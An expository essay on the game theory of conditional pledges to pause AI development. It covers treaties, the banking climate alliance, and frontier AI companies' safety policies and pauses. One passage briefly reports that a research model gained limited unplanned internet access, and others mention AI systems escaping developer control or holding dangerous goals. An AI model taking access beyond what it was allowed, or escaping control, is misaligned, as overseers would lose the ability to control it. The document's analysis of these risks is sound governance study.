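Announcements are weak evidence even in the assurance game. A firm that plans to continue gets 3 if its rival pauses and 2 if its rival continues, so it has a reason to say it will pause. Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, credits this point to the game theorist Robert Aumann, but notes that talking helps people coordinate in experiments, at least when their payoffs are symmetric.

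### "I pause if you do"

In the assurance game, A could solve the problem alone by binding itself to pause whatever happens. B would then get 4 by pausing and 3 by continuing, so B would pause too. If A did the same in the prisoner's dilemma, B would continue and leave A with 0. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided promise of this kind brings about cooperation in that game.

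A **competitor-contingent commitment**, whose force depends on what rival firms do or can do, avoids this risk. The simplest version is "I pause if you do." Suppose each of two firms can sign this pledge, and the pause happens only if both sign.

| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| A does not sign | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

This table applies to both games, because neither firm pauses alone. Signing can't leave a firm worse off, but it achieves nothing unless the other firm signs too. If signing involves legal expense or annoys investors, each firm may wait for the other to sign, and both continue. Loose wording can also lead both to continue. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) point out in *A commitment folk theorem* that if each firm promises to match whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both pause or both continue.

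A participation threshold solves the waiting problem by letting a firm commit to a pause before the pause begins. Each firm signs a binding pledge that takes effect when the last required signature arrives. Once A has signed, B knows that its own signature will start the pause and raise its payoff from 2 to 4. A can foresee this, so it has a reason to sign first. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) observes that a set of one-sided conditional commitments can be equivalent to a joint unconditional one, so the firms don't need a joint contract.

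With more firms, someone has to choose the threshold. Suppose each of ten firms can pause at a cost of 4 to itself and a benefit of 1 to each of the ten. If *k* firms pause, each of them gets *k* − 4, and each of the others gets *k*. With a threshold of five, five firms will sign and get 1 each. None of them can leave without ending the pause, but the other five get 5 each and have no reason to join. With a threshold of ten, every firm is essential and gets 6, but any one of them can block the pause. If each firm has a 5 percent chance of refusing for an unrelated reason, a threshold of ten fails about 40 percent of the time and a threshold of eight only about 1 percent. But with a threshold of eight, two firms can stay out on purpose and get 8 each while the others get 4.

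### What conditional pledges can achieve

Conditional pledges can also contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The researchers solve this by making each pledge depend on the other pledge, not on the action it leads to. In another of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never the worse choice, and if both spouses do so, the lawyers cooperate.

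Moshe Tennenholtz had used a similar idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), where each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action. In the pause game, a firm could submit a program that pauses if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise continues. If both firms submit this program, both pause. A firm that submits anything else gets at most 2, so neither gains by changing. Requiring an exact copy is fragile, since an extra space in one program would end the pause. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes work from 2025 by Cooper and colleagues in which programs simulate each other instead.

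Kalai and colleagues proved a more general result. For any two-player game with finitely many actions, they constructed a set of optional pledges. The equilibria of the game with these pledges cover every outcome, including lotteries over outcomes, that gives each player at least as much as that player can secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a firm can secure 2 by continuing, so the theorem covers every outcome in which each firm receives at least 2 on average.

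The lotteries matter when only one side can win. Suppose a prize is worth 10 to one firm if the other gives way, and fighting over it leaves each firm with 2. If both firms decide independently and at random whether to give way, the most they can each average is 3⅛, which is also the limit of Tennenholtz's result. A pledge that includes a fair draw raises this average to 5. For the draw, each firm submits a sealed 1 or 2. Firm A wins if the numbers match, and firm B wins if they differ. A firm that picks its number at random has an even chance of winning whatever the other submits.

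The theorem shows that pledges can support a joint pause, but not that firms will agree on one, because a joint race is also an equilibrium. The firms also have to reveal their pledges to each other, which *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns may be impractical. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theorem to players with private information by letting them disclose it on condition that others do the same.

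### Pledges in the laboratory

Most national pledges under the Paris climate agreement are unconditional. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) blame this for much of the free-riding that followed. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) tested an alternative in experiments, letting each participant promise to contribute if at least *k* people contributed in total. People contributed significantly more than under ordinary voluntary contributions, even when they did not know how much the others valued the result.

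If people use such a system only once, it can still end with nobody contributing. Oechssler therefore has them repeat it and make two statements each round. A firm might say it will pause for one month if the others do, and for two months if the others pause for two. If nobody accepts the longer pause, the shorter one still holds, so a firm can propose more without risking what the group already has. Oechssler reports that the method has worked in groups of up to 15, and that a version of it raised more than €60,000 for Ukraine from people who promised to give X euros if at least X people gave that much.

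Other institutions have worked less well in larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let participants set up an institution to enforce cooperation, but it almost never formed once groups grew from four people to eight or twelve. The procedure may explain the difference, since getting twelve people to agree on an institution is harder than letting each of them state a condition.

In the conditional-pledge experiments, the system carried out every promise automatically, whereas governments and firms have to carry out their own. The public may also not respond to a conditional promise as the theory expects. For *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran survey experiments in ten major emitting countries and found that only unconditional pledges increased support for ambitious climate policy abroad.

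### Cheating in secret

Suppose both firms have signed, but one could secretly continue. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating brings 5 if nobody notices. If the other firm detects this with probability *q* and ends the pause at once, cheating brings an average of 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 5 − 3*q*. Honest pausing brings 4, so cheating has no advantage when *q* is at least 1/3, which even a fairly unreliable inspector can achieve. In the assurance game, cheating brings at most 3, so inspections serve only to reassure the firms.

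The calculation assumes that the other firm finds out at once. If discovery takes half of the period, even a caught cheat averages 3.5, and *q* has to be at least 2/3. If it takes more than two-thirds of the period, cheating is the better choice even when discovery is certain. Cheating is also the better choice if the cheat gains a lead that the other firm cannot reverse. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, raise this problem for a country that promises not to use a decisive AI advantage against its rivals. Penalties that look large today might look trivial to a government that had such an advantage, and its intentions might have changed by then.

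Imperfect observation can undermine a commitment even when no one secretly breaks it. In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), Kyle Bagwell examined a leader who moves first and a follower who sometimes misreads the leader's move. The example below has the same structure.

| | Follower builds a small factory | Follower builds a large factory |
|---|---|---|
| Leader builds a large factory | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
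| Leader builds a small factory | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader builds a large factory, the follower responds with a small one, and the leader gets 5. This is no longer an equilibrium if the follower misreads the choice 1 percent of the time. A follower that is sure the leader will build a large factory treats any sign of a small one as an error and builds a small factory anyway. The leader can then get 6 by switching to a small factory, so the follower can't be sure the leader will build a large one. In the only equilibrium where neither firm randomizes, the leader builds a small factory and the follower builds a large one, as if they had moved at the same time, and the leader gets 4. This is true no matter how rare the errors are.

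Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomization. In the example, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader builds a large factory 99 percent of the time. When the follower sees a small factory, it is equally likely to be real or an error, and the follower builds large about half the time. This deters the leader from building small more often, and the leader earns 4.99 on average. Van Damme and Hurkens gave reasons to expect this equilibrium when errors are rare. Rivals can read a published pledge without error, so Bagwell's problem mainly concerns decisions they have to infer, such as whether a firm has stopped training a model.

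### Rushing to commit first

A conditional pledge doesn't have to be fair. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could promise to pause in six months out of ten if B pauses in all ten, and to continue in all ten otherwise. B would average 2.4 by accepting and 2 by refusing, so it would accept. A would average 4.4, more than the 4 it would get from an equal pause.

Whichever firm commits first can make this demand, so each has a reason to hurry. If both publish it at the same time, neither firm's condition holds, both continue, and each gets 2. In *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that agents who want to commit before their rivals may do so before thinking carefully about the consequences. A fallback clause would help by committing A to an equal pause if B has made an incompatible demand and B's pledge contains the same clause. A would still concede nothing to a rival that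 refuses to compromise.

### Treaties that wait for enough members

Many treaties have participation thresholds. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, required at least 11 ratifications from countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption. It took effect on schedule in January 1989, and every country eventually joined. But manufacturers were developing substitutes, which made its task easier than that of most treaties, and it also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions made staying out less attractive as membership grew, which is like reducing the payoff from continuing alone from 5 to 3. Ao and Wu find a similar effect in a model of people who use AI agents to deal with each other. Users whose agents can only cooperate can be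 exploited, but if they can refuse to deal with uncommitted partners, even selfish people may commit.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, shows how a threshold gives bargaining power to the last countries needed to meet it. The treaty could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including rich and formerly communist countries that had produced 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 percent, refused to ratify, which made Russia, with 17 percent, essential. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The threshold applied only to the treaty's taking effect, so Canada's withdrawal in 2011 did not release the other countries.

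The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can take effect only after all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear technology ratify it. Several, including the United States and China, have not, so it has never taken effect. Still, North Korea is the only country that has announced a nuclear test since 1998. Countries may be refraining because others do, as in the assurance game, or because they have little need to test.

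### The banks that left together

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and grew to more than 140. Members promised to bring the emissions linked to their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. The alliance had no participation threshold, so each bank's promise applied regardless of how many others joined, and any bank could leave without a penalty.

Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on December 6, 2024, and the other five of the six largest US banks had followed by January 7. Large Canadian banks left later that month. The remaining members loosened their rules in April, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left over the summer. The alliance closed in October 2025.

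The departures look like an assurance game unravelling. If a bank stays only while it is at least two-thirds confident that its rivals will stay, a few departures can push it below that level. But the banks also faced the same political pressure at the same time. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election, and Republican officials were accusing climate alliances of boycotting fossil fuels and breaking antitrust law. The order of departures doesn't show whether banks left because their rivals did or because of this pressure.

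We also learn little about how firms would treat a costly promise. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez found in *Business as Usual* (2024) that members had not cut their lending to high-emission industries any more than other banks had. A threshold might not have saved the alliance either. If every bank's promise had lapsed once membership fell below 100, no bank would have had to act almost alone, but the alliance would have collapsed sooner.

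### Models of an AI race

In recent models of AI development, the danger of the technology largely determines which game the players are in. We can see why by adding a possible disaster to the prisoner's dilemma above. Suppose the disaster has a 15 percent chance of happening if one firm continues and a 30 percent chance if both do, and that it would reduce each firm's payoff by *D*.

| Loss from disaster (*D*) | Best choice if the rival pauses | Best choice if the rival continues |
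|---|---|---|
| Below 6.7 | Continue | Continue |
| 6.7 to 13.3 | Pause | Continue |
| Above 13.3 | Pause | Pause |

The middle row is an assurance game, and in the bottom row the firms don't need a commitment. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find the same three situations in a model of two countries that could develop superintelligence. They add a fourth, in which the leading country pauses because it fears disaster but the one behind races to overtake it. Racing is most likely when the countries are almost level. Pausing becomes easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage and when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. These results depend on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. The model also assumes that a country has no risk of causing a catastrophe if it pauses and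 a 15 percent risk if it races.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that the danger comes only from developing more advanced technology. If firms see each other stop immediately and know that both are rational, they stop at or before a definite point, because each knows that the other will follow. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When firms doubt each other's rationality, faster detection doesn't always help, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped and so may prefer to stop second.

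*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research. Firms can race, or they can pace themselves by keeping level with safety research. When the risk is low, they race. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race if any firm stops pacing itself. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at all times is not.

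Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. Suppose racing raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, safety research moves at half the speed of racing, and firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year. Suppose also that the risk is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. The formulas then give these limits.

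| Yearly risk while technology is ahead of safety | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any delay |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

The limits assume that firms know the risk and agree on it, so they may be less generous than they look. A firm that thinks the risk is 4 percent will race no matter how quickly it can observe its rival. The model also counts only the firms' lost profits. If firms cared about harm to others, pacing would be easier to sustain.

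*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of a rule that binds every company in a race. Without such a rule, the model's three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would be best for the companies themselves, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one company slows to that pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in this model.

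Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at that speed. Delay is valuable in the model because safety knowledge accumulates every month. If it did not, slowing down would mainly prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems.

A pause can also become harder to enforce as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that stop advancing their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the beginning of the pause, but less than six months two years later. The other country then has less time to respond, so both have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile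 after about 19 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The countries could slow this process by limiting new chips as well as new models.

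## AI companies' conditional commitments to pause

No treaty limits how fast AI companies may advance, so a company that promises to pause must decide for itself what to do if its rivals continue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the best-documented record of trying to resolve this problem. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

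### The promise of 2023

The original policy sorted AI models into safety levels, an idea Anthropic took from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required its own safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to test its models at least every three months, and whenever their effective computing power (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips) had grown fourfold. If a model reached a level whose safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training or delay the release until they were. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford to pause.

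Anthropic allowed itself one narrow **escape clause**, under which it could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help prevent it. A competitor's carelessness alone would not have qualified. The company would consult governments before loosening the restrictions and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

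The weak point of Anthropic's commitment was that its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. A Green Bank client, by contrast, could not change the date on her savings account.

### An exception for careless competitors

In October 2024 Anthropic added a much wider exception. If another leading developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge how much risk AI systems, including its own, posed and press the US government to regulate them. This exception made the pause a **competitor-contingent commitment** 16 months before the revision that drew most of the criticism.

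Anthropic reasoned that once a rival had created the danger, its own model would add little to it. This argument is more convincing for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so a second careless model gives him little he did not already have. But if a powerful system might escape its developer's control, each new system adds another chance of disaster.

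Anthropic changed other terms shortly before they would have applied. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level before it trained any model that needed the third, but it dropped this promise in March 2025. On May 14, 2025, it decided that its level-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under level-3 safeguards. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the risk. Both arguments may be right, but outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic had improved its rules or changed them for convenience. Flood and Isard raised the same problem about central banks.

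Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### Why Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause

On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the next threshold because it could not yet automate the work of a junior AI researcher. The company added that such automation was becoming difficult to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

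Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry-wide recommendations, a developer whose AI can automate research should be able to argue convincingly that even a hostile government could not steal the AI, that the developer's own chief executive could not misuse it, and that the AI has no dangerous goals. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

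Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one careful developer stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Like the firm that pauses alone in the prisoner's dilemma, this developer would lose, but Anthropic thinks society would lose too. Anthropic acknowledged that no developer had yet faced this situation.

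The argument depends on whether a careful company at the front improves its rivals' behaviour more than it speeds them up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices once they start losing recruits over them, but he concedes that a company in the lead also accelerates the field.

Defenders of the change also argue that a costly response discourages a company from admitting that the trigger has occurred. Suppose that wrongly clearing a model would cost a company 200 and a pause would cost it 100. The company will declare the threshold crossed only if it thinks the chance is above 50 percent. If the declaration leads only to extra monitoring and reports, at a cost of 5, the company will make it whenever the chance is above 2.5 percent. The company's willingness to declare matters because outsiders mostly do not see its test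 results. However, the example favors the new policy by assuming that monitoring would prevent the harm as well as a pause would.

### The three scenarios of Appendix A

Anthropic retained some commitments to delay in an appendix about competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, leaves the three scenarios unchanged from February. In early November the company was considering another update, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

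| Scenario | Trigger | Response | What Anthropic has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead | How far behind its rivals are, and how good its own argument is |
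| All close competitors well protected | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs | How safe its rivals are, and how it compares |
| A competitor's better safeguard | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | How much the safeguard helps, and what it would cost |

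Anthropic makes the judgment in every row of the table. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, decide whether a safety argument is good enough. If they want to go ahead largely because rivals are creating the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. If the public version of a report on a highly capable model omits important information, outside experts must review the full text, but they can only comment on it.

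The two commitments to delay also depend on what counts as "highly capable". In February this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The definition is now met if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, double the rate means 81-fold growth, because two years' growth has to fit into one.

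The July revision narrowed this definition. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace was constant or slowing. The company said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define.

### When a close rival is careless

Appendix A requires no delay in the race scenario people worry about most. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model with doubtful safeguards, and a rival one month behind has worse ones. Anthropic does not have a clear lead, and its close competitors are not all well protected, so the appendix allows it to go ahead.

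Anthropic may also go ahead if that rival is the only careless one. Suppose it has four close competitors and is 95 percent sure that each is well protected. If these judgements are independent, it is only about 81 percent sure that all four are, which may not amount to strong evidence. A single holdout can block the delay, as in the ten-firm example where every firm has to sign. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post by a software developer, makes the same complaint about another Anthropic pledge, which was to slow down only if every rival did too. The post says this pledge "never has to be kept" because one rival will never slow down.

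Three other situations call for no delay under the appendix:

- Anthropic cannot tell how close its rivals are or how well they protect their models. The company expects this to be common, and says it will use its best judgement.
- A model could help experts to create new biological weapons but does not meet the definition of "highly capable", which concerns only the automation of AI research. Anthropic has separate plans for safeguards against such weapons, but the appendix does not back them with a delay.
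- Anthropic had a clear lead and has used it up. A company six months ahead could delay for about six months, and could then resume even if it had not contained the risk.

In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence saying that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. Anthropic would have had this discretion without the sentence.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

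The blogger Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the earlier versions of the policy, and that by abandoning them Anthropic has made it harder for governments and other companies to trust any such promise. Zvi credits the company for announcing the change in advance instead of quietly ignoring the old rule. But because Anthropic can also rewrite the new policy at any time, Zvi treats it as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

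Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. He thinks committing to specific measures was a mistake and ambitious public goals work better. In his post on the revision, he pointed out that the company had always been able to amend the policy and had warned that it might relax its requirements if rivals did not match them. But he accepted that Anthropic had let people think it was binding itself. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, had a mixed view of the new version.

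Karnofsky's point about the warning holds for anyone who first read the policy after October 2024. But someone who took a job at Anthropic in early 2024 because of the pause clause had seen only the exception for extreme emergencies.

Anthropic's old promise had also produced much of its benefit by the time the company withdrew it. Zvi accepts that it led Anthropic to build stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. Anthropic would have kept these gains whether or not it later paused, so by 2026 it was mainly weighing the downsides of keeping its word. Woodford's central bank is in the same position once firms have set their prices.

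It would be time inconsistency in the strict sense only if nothing unforeseen had happened, and Anthropic can say that governments acted more slowly than it had hoped. But competition was not a surprise, since Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023 and had written an exception in case other developers were reckless.

A commitment may restrain a company slightly even if the company can rewrite it. To drop its commitment to pause, Anthropic needed its board's approval, had to publish the new text, and drew considerable public criticism. These were small deterrents for a company that expected to lose its competitive position if it paused.

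### What other companies promise

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta made voluntary commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments make no exception for cases where competitors go ahead, but each company chooses its own thresholds and can write such an exception into them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments unless Anthropic's definition of intolerable risk already takes into account what its rivals are doing.

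The companies' own frameworks are more cautious about acting alone. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) cites this clause as evidence that companies have made their own rules depend on what competitors do.

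In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause is narrower because it applies only after a particular event and sets conditions on the response.

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model at its highest risk level if the company could not reduce the danger. But a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's might no longer qualify. A company can therefore make a pause depend on its competitors without mentioning them in an exception.

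In all three companies' frameworks, the requirements can loosen if a rival is careless. Under Appendix A, Anthropic also has to do more if its competitors do well.

### What happened when the pressure rose

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a pause, but did not call for a pause itself. Fist and Khan note in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the number of signatories later passed 1,300 and that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support.

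On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and error. From September 20 to October 1, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. 80,000 Hours also reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks and used the time to tighten security, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers later told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but the company released it.

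OpenAI seems to have made these decisions at the time. Under its 2025 framework, it would halt development if a model reached the highest risk level without adequate safeguards, not after an incident such as unplanned internet access. Discretion let the company respond to an event that its rule for halting did not cover. But rivals could not have known beforehand that OpenAI would stop, so they could not have planned to stop with it.

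### Anthropic meets its threshold

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet Anthropic's own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though the company was unsure. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

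*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with two earlier versions. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and that it might meet the threshold imminently. Expectations are a useful part of the definition because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has doubled, the research behind the improvement is already over.

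The measured acceleration was also close to the limit. In August Anthropic had reported that it was less than a factor of 2, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic has kept its forecasts for future models confidential.

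The declaration committed Anthropic to more security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, but it apparently did not require a pause. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead unlikely, and nobody has produced strong evidence that all of Anthropic's close competitors have contained the risk.

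Anthropic's older policy, version 2.2, would have been stricter. It required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic would have had to stop training without it. That rule might have forced a pause at about this point. But if defenders of the new policy are right that companies are reluctant to declare a threshold met when doing so would force them to pause, Anthropic might not have declared this one met.

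### A delay that no rule required

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He explained that the company had decided to require better alignment and security first, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

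The declaration about the threshold cannot have triggered the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on October 26, in its original filing to investors. The post also objects that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

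Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had interpreted that same filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow the frontier by itself. Anthropic did slow its own training for at least six weeks while its rivals were free to continue, which is more than Appendix A required. But the effect on the race may be tiny. In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and so does everyone else's research. The repaired security is therefore a better justification for the delay than the lost time.

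Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As with the training delay, the company made this choice at the time, and it decides when the hold ends.

Amodei's announcement included one new conditional rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety work during the wait, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

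*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested waiting periods for new AI models, using a model built by the AI Futures Project. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. It is still much larger than the estimate for the training delay, probably because the wait repeats with each new AI model, while the training delay happens only once.

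In the same essay, Amodei made a broader promise that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, although he considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might overtake democratic ones. The trigger is the company's own belief, and Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how he would find out that he was wrong.

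Lifland and colleagues disagree with him about the halt itself. They want developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If those negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. Their plan also depends on what competitors do, but it starts with a pause, whereas Appendix A permits development to continue unless the rivals qualify.

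### A shared limit on predicting text

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a measurable trigger that would apply to all developers. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and none would cross a limit until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three pieces that actually come next. These correspond to 1, 2 and 3 bits of surprise, an average of 2, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the agreed limit would be a minimum.

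A number like this is easier to check than the "strong argument" that Anthropic's policy calls for. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that such a number would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. They also report four difficulties that Pachocki himself names.

Perplexity is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into pieces differently. Suppose a passage has a total surprise of 500 bits under each of two models. If one company divides the passage into 250 pieces, its model's perplexity is 4. If the other divides it into 200 longer pieces, its model's perplexity is about 5.7, although both models predict the passage equally well. Developers could avoid this by measuring surprise per letter, but they would also have to agree on a test passage that was not in any of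 their models' training data.

Perplexity also does not measure the abilities that people fear, such as designing a virus or deceiving developers. Nobody knows how low it can go, because some of what people write is unpredictable, so it is hard to say how much a further improvement would matter. Pachocki's remaining difficulty is that models also improve after pretraining, in ways that perplexity does not measure.

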